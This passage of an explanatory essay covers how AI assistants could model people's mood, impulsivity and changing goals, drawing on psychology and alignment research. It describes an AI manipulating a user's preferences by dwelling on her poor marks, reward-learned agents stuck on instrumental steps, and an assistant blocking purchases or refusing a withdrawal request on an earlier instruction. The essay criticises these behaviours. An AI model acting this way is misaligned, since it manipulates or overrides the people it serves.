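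perceived result = actual result + δ × previous mood

Two features of a person were fairly stable between sessions. The weight she gave to results correlated at 0.49 to 0.62, and her baseline mood correlated at 0.59 in the quiz and 0.46 in the puzzles but wasn't reliably stable in the lottery. For the puzzles, changing the order of good and bad results between sessions made no significant difference to this stability, so the estimates seem to describe the person and not just her luck.

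An AI would need the parameter δ to correct for mood's effect on how rewards feel, but δ did much worse. Its estimates didn't correlate significantly between sessions in any task. When the researchers simulated people with a known δ and a realistic amount of noise, their estimates correlated with the true values at less than 0.40. The average δ across all participants wasn't significantly different from zero either, so an AI can't take a typical value from this study and apply it to everyone. Mood may still affect how rewards feel, as Eldar and Niv's slot-machine experiment suggested, but Carrillo and colleagues show that this effect is hard to measure from mood ratings alone.

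### Do the findings travel?

Most laboratory findings come from a few rich countries, so anyone building an AI for worldwide use needs to know whether they hold elsewhere. In *The Globalizability of Temporal Discounting* (2022), Ruggeri and colleagues asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between sums of money paid at different times, with amounts adjusted for local currencies and incomes. The familiar anomalies, such as discounting small sums more steeply than large ones, appeared consistently across the sample.

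People on low incomes did not differ significantly from others in their overall pattern of choices. Choices were more strongly related to the broader economy, and people in countries with greater inequality, higher inflation and worse financial conditions more often preferred the sooner payment or chose inconsistently. This fits the idea that impatience can be a sensible response to risk, because money promised for next year is worth less where prices are rising fast. However, a correlation between countries can't prove that explanation.

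The AI would still learn little about her from knowing her country. The *Global Preference Survey*, which Falk and colleagues reported in 2018, measured patience and other preferences in 80,000 people across 76 countries. Preferences varied substantially between countries, but even more among people within the same country.

Researchers can train one model on a great many human choices instead of assembling a prior from separate findings. Binz and colleagues did this in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025). They built their model, Centaur, by further training a language model from Meta's Llama family on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also kept its advantage when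 the researchers changed a task's story, added a third option to a game that had offered two, or tested it on logical reasoning, which its training data didn't cover.

These results are impressive, but researchers dispute how Centaur achieves them. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to always give one particular answer. A person would have obeyed, but on some of them Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices well. It may have been relying on patterns in earlier answers without using the instructions much. If so, it could fail in a new setting where people's aims have changed but their recent behaviour looks familiar.

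The new settings in which Centaur was tested were also experiments, whose instructions usually made the participants' aims clear. The smoker has no instructions when she buys a packet of cigarettes, so her aims are much harder to infer.

### From the average person to one person

Average effects that have held up across many people and places are a good basis for a prior. The anomalies in discounting are probably the best example. An AI that expects people to be more impatient about small sums than large ones will be right more often than one that assumes perfect consistency. Sarma and colleagues wanted replication to focus on "linchpin" findings, whose confirmation would raise confidence in a whole body of research. A prior built on such findings would be safer than one built on a single laboratory's latest result.

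An estimate for one person has to meet a higher standard. Suppose a woman's score on a self-control task is two standard deviations more impulsive than average. If the task's reliability is 0.31, the best estimate of her lasting level is only 0.31 × 2 = 0.62 standard deviations above average. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% range runs from about 0.3 below average to 1.5 above it, so she may not be unusually impulsive. With the same score on a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.67, the estimate would be 1.34, with a range from 0.4 to 2.3. The AI could then be fairly confident that she is more impulsive than most people, as the questionnaire defines impulsiveness.

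The harm a mistake could do also matters. A bank that offers every customer an optional one-day delay on large purchases needs to know only the average effect, because customers who don't want the delay can decline it. An assistant that blocks this woman's purchases because of her score is relying on a number that might be quite different next month.

Repeating a test reduces the noise. If each attempt has a reliability of 0.31 and its errors are independent, the average of nine attempts has a reliability of about 0.80. An assistant that someone uses every day could collect that much data within weeks, provided she doesn't change in the meantime. But nine rounds of the Stroop task would measure more precisely how much a printed word interferes with her naming of colours, without showing whether she wants to smoke.

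## When a person's goals change, which should an AI serve?

A student has used an AI planning assistant since school. When she started a medical degree, she told it to keep her on course to become a doctor, even if she later complained. Two years later, after a term in which she failed two exams, she asks it to cancel her revision timetable, withdraw her from the degree and plan her applications to study music.

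The assistant could look for signs of whether she has revised her goal, lapsed from it or postponed it, as with the smoker. But suppose she really does want to be a musician now. Her old instruction still conflicts with her new one, and the assistant may also have a fair guess at what she will want when she is forty. It could not determine which of these goals to serve by gathering more evidence about what she wants at each age.

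### A new goal or a new route to the old one

She may have chosen medicine as a way to help people, and now think she would help them more by teaching music to children. In that case her end is the same and only the means have changed. Or she may care less about helping people than she did and want to play music instead. The difference matters because beliefs about means can be false. If she is leaving because she thinks nobody recovers from two failed exams, the assistant can find out how many students do.

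*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that an AI that confuses means with ends can do a lot of harm. Its example fits a musician's life. Suppose an ordinary day is worth 0 to her, a rehearsal day −1 and a concert day 20. On 1% of ordinary days she gets a booking, and then she rehearses. The next day she can play the concert or rehearse again, and after the concert she goes back to ordinary days. If she always plays the concert, she gains 19 units every 102 days on average, or about 0.19 a day.

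Now suppose an AI has noticed how readily she rehearses and scores each rehearsal at +1. By its count, playing concerts earns 21 units every 102 days, or 0.21 a day, while endless rehearsal earns 1 a day, so it will keep postponing the concert. She actually loses 1 unit every day, the worst possible result in this example, even though the AI misjudged only the rehearsals.

Standard reward-learning methods can produce this error. When people compare two short stretches of activity, they consider where each one leads. The student might prefer an evening of revision to an evening with friends because revision leads to a medical career. But the usual algorithm treats her choice as a comparison of only the rewards within each evening, so it infers that she enjoys revising. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps in this way, the algorithm can learn the long-run value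 of each situation and treat it as the immediate reward.

They also describe a program that learned its rewards from human feedback on a video game. It climbed a ladder on the way to a key, then stayed at the top indefinitely. Their proof of severe harm covers only the simple example, but they expect similar trouble wherever a goal is hard to reach again and the steps toward it are unpleasant but easy to repeat. Medical training fits this description, since a student qualifies once but can always take another exam.

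### How steady are people's judgements?

The student's new preference may also be less settled than it sounds. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients could differ in eight ways, including their years on the waiting list, their number of dependent children and how much they drank. Of the 1,410 participants, the researchers analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five planned sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session.

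When people faced the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were less consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. Keswani and colleagues argue that this instability isn't just random noise, partly because it rose with the difficulty of the choice. But the Boltzmann formula, which includes only random error, also predicts the most inconsistency when two options are nearly equal. The models they fitted to each person's separate sessions are better evidence of real change, because the models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

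Less stable people were harder to predict. When the researchers trained a neural network on each person's answers separately, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable. With a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Some gap is unavoidable because no model can predict answers that vary at random. But errors for the least stable group also tended to grow with the number of questions since training, which suggests that some of these people were changing how they decided.

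Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection, from changes due to tiredness, inattention or other arbitrary causes. An AI should follow only the legitimate ones. But many participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' features, and they may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered to them. Their choices looked the same either way, so the researchers call for methods that also collect people's reasons.

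The study covered only days and asked members of the public about imaginary patients, so it can't show how often people change their minds about a career. Still, it gives the assistant good reason to ask the student why she wants to leave, and to ask again in a few weeks whether she still does. If her answer changes, the first one was probably not settled. If it doesn't, she may have changed her goal for good reasons or may still be in the same low mood.

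### When the assistant can change the student

The assistant's own advice may affect what she wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this. They give a person a cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and a different reward function for each state. An AI's action can change both the world and θ:

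P(next situation, next θ | situation, θ, action)

If one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the AI can follow it. Otherwise, someone has to decide which reward functions count.

Scoring each year by what the student wants in that year can give the assistant a reason to change what she wants. Suppose a year of medicine is worth 10 to her, given the goals she had before the bad term. The assistant could spend a year steering her towards music by dwelling on her poor marks, which would make that year worth −5 to her. Every later year would then be worth 12 to the musician she had become. Over eight years, leaving her alone scores 80 and steering her scores 79. Over nine years, the scores are 90 and 91, so an assistant that plans nine years ahead will steer her.

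Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for influence that can't be undone. If the person's average reward afterwards would be higher than it could be without the influence, an AI that plans far enough ahead will influence her. Making the AI plan only a short way ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets a user's attention immediately but loses her trust later, so an AI that ignores that loss has more reason to use it.

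They compare eight ways of deciding what the AI should maximise, and find a cost in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Cost |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Hers at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she ends up approving |
| Hers at the start | The AI may hold her to old goals, even if they make her miserable |
| What hers would have been at each moment without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on those views, and may still influence her badly |
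| Hers at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how she changes | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Hers now, looking only one step ahead | The AI is less capable and may still use tricks that work quickly |
| That of one version of her, chosen in advance as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| That of every version of her she could become, none of which may be worse off than if the AI did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

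An AI that follows the student's original instruction relies on her judgement at the start. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger of this with the example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Chatbot training is closer to using the person's judgement at the end, because raters assess an answer after it may have persuaded or flattered them.

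The mathematics can't show which row is right. The same numbers could describe an app that turns someone into a conspiracy theorist or a teacher who inspires a love of music, and most people would judge the two very differently. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows all the person's possible reward functions and how she moves between them, so the difficulties they describe would remain even if an AI could measure people perfectly. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

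### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that an AI should still try to improve a person's wellbeing, but within limits on how it changes what she wants. They suggest five:

- It should not create lasting conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- She should be able to endorse the whole course of events when she looks back on it.
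- It should not shift her preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed otherwise.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should favour keeping her options open.

The third limit caps the distance between the student's expected preferences with the AI and without it, both at each step and in total. Suppose her wish to study music, on a scale from 0 to 1, would reach 0.6 by the summer without the AI and 0.8 with it. The difference of 0.2 would count against the AI's allowance.

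Kanwal and Tran don't say how large the allowance should be, and they acknowledge that their five limits are normative choices and others are possible. They also accept that comparing the student with how she would be without the AI is a poor guide when her existing path involves something like addiction. The second limit has the same weakness as judging by her views at the end, since an AI could change her until she endorsed what it had done. But the limits on false beliefs and on closing off options would help her whichever career she chose. They would forbid the AI from dwelling on her marks to make her chances look worse than they are.

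### The student now and the student before

Decision theory usually tells people to act on their present values, and an assistant that did the same would help a student leave a course she no longer wanted to take. It is her life, and she would have to sit through the lectures. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. After he lost the desire, he asked whether it gave him any reason to write poems. Another philosopher, Richard Brandt, thought it would be strange for people to base a decision partly on what they wanted ten years ago.

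But a person's present request may not express her present values. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is keeping him from acting on them. Brenda, also an atheist, is deeply moved by a Michelangelo sculpture and converts. When she asks for a priest after a car accident on the way home, she is acting on her new values. If the student is like Bill, helping her withdraw this week would fail even her present self. However, an observer who sees only the requests can't tell Bill from Brenda, and Pettigrew's reading of Bill relies on a judgement about which of his wishes are really his.

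The case for following the earlier plan is that people sometimes need protection from a temporary change in what they want. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) gives the example of someone who installs an app at 12:59 to limit herself to five minutes of social media, because she knows that by 1:05 she will want thirty. The student's instruction to ignore her complaints was meant to work the same way. But if people always had to follow the plan that once seemed best, like the resolute agent with the gym membership, they could never act on a new preference. And while the app's user will be glad of the limit by 1:31, the student may never again want to be a doctor.

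Pettigrew gives another reason not to ignore the past. He imagines a woman who gave up time with friends to study, so that she could support herself while she played in a band. Then her values change and she wants to study physics, and she owes her place on the course to those earlier sacrifices. He argues that she is obliged to give her past selves' values some weight, much as people might consider the wishes of a grandmother who worked hard to educate them. Similarly, the student's school grades may help her get into a music course. Pettigrew's argument differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, which it resembles, because it rests on what she owes her past selves and doesn't depend on the lost effort making medicine a better choice now.

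### The student later

Someone considering whether to leave medical training will live with the result for decades, so perhaps her later self should decide. The philosopher L. A. Paul points out that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change a person's core values. A career might too. If she becomes a doctor, she may be glad she did, and an AI assistant might take this as a reason to keep her in medicine.

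Pettigrew shows why a person can't choose between two careers by asking whether she will be glad of her choice. Suppose that as a doctor she would rate medicine at 8 and music at 5, while as a musician she would rate music at 6 and medicine at 3. She would be glad of either choice. He argues that she should compare how much she would value each life while living it, 8 for medicine and 6 for music, and also consider what she values now.

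Her later approval is an even worse guide if the assistant helped to produce it. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raise this problem for the idea that a nudge is acceptable if the person is happy about it afterwards. In Pettigrew's version, a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a man adopt a child. He comes to love the child and is glad when he learns what the government did. The nudge is acceptable by that standard, although it plainly failed to respect his autonomy.

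### What she would want on reflection

The assistant could instead ask what she would choose if she were rested, knew the facts and had thought it through. This would deal with a false belief about failed exams, and it seems the right response to Bill. But her answer may depend on which goals she has when she reflects. She might ask herself whether she would rather love medicine or love music. As Pettigrew notes, such preferences often change along with the preferences they are about, so the would-be doctor and the would-be musician may each prefer to stay as they are.

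The philosopher Agnes Callard identifies a different limit in *Proleptic Reasons*. People sometimes pursue something before they can fully appreciate its value, as when a student who doesn't yet enjoy classical music sets out to understand it. Callard argues that the student is trying to acquire a new value, one she couldn't reach by rational extrapolation from her current desires. Callard calls this *aspiration* in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, and distinguishes it both from becoming a more coherent version of oneself and from changes that happen to a person. If the student is an aspirant, an AI that worked out the implications of her existing values would miss the value she is trying to acquire.

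*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, agrees that the phenomenon is real but objects that her aspirants seem to respect their pursuits only intellectually, without desiring them. The objection is fair in this student's case, because she probably loves playing already. She may learn a good deal from ordinary reflection on that love, though not what ten years of music would teach her to value.

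### A compromise among her selves

Pettigrew's own proposal is to treat a person as a group of selves who exist at different times. Whichever self is deciding should use a weighted average of all their values:

value of an option = Σ (weight of each self × that self's value for the option)

| | Medicine | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Her earlier self | 10 | 2 |
| Her present self | 3 | 9 |
| Her later self on that path | 8 | 6 |

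With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, medicine is worth 5.9 and music 6.7, so she should leave. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, medicine is worth 7.3 and music 5.3, so she should stay. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one through sacrifices, shared memories and beliefs, or shared values. But he finds few strict rules for setting the weights, and adding up the values of different selves also requires measuring them on a common scale.

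The compromise is attractive because no self can simply overrule the others, but it is riskier for an AI to apply it on her behalf than for her to apply it herself. Pettigrew imagines choosing between two menus. With the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. With the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and then you get the chocolate. He thinks the first menu is obviously better, and for someone choosing her own dessert it is. But an assistant applying the same rule for her could raise its score by making her easier to please, as in the nine-year plan. Giving less weight to selves with very different values would reduce this incentive but not remove it.

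### What the assistant can learn from psychology

Evidence about mood, impulse and momentum can help the assistant apply these standards. A bad term may have lowered her estimate of how much she enjoys medicine, as the models of mood predict, and nothing will correct that estimate if she stops attending. A few days on a hospital ward once she feels better would test it. A request to withdraw made on the night her marks arrived deserves less weight than one she repeats in a calm week. But people tend to cling to goals they have nearly reached, so if she still wanted to leave with only a term left before qualifying, that would be some evidence that she meant it.

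If these checks find no low mood, impulse or false belief, then she has a settled wish to be a musician, and her earlier wish to be a doctor was equally settled. Psychology can't determine which wish has authority.

An assistant's best default is probably to serve the person's present self, once it has checked for temporary errors. Under the other standards, it would enforce a wish she has given up, decide for her how to weigh her competing goals, or defer to a future self that its own advice helps to create. Her old instruction is still a good reason to ask whether this is the kind of complaint she had in mind, but not to refuse to send the letter.

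Before sending it, the assistant could ask the medical school whether she can take a year's leave instead. This would keep both careers open, and she might accept it whether or not her mind is made up. But if the music school holds its auditions next month, she could miss them by waiting, so the assistant should tell her the date and help her prepare while she decides.
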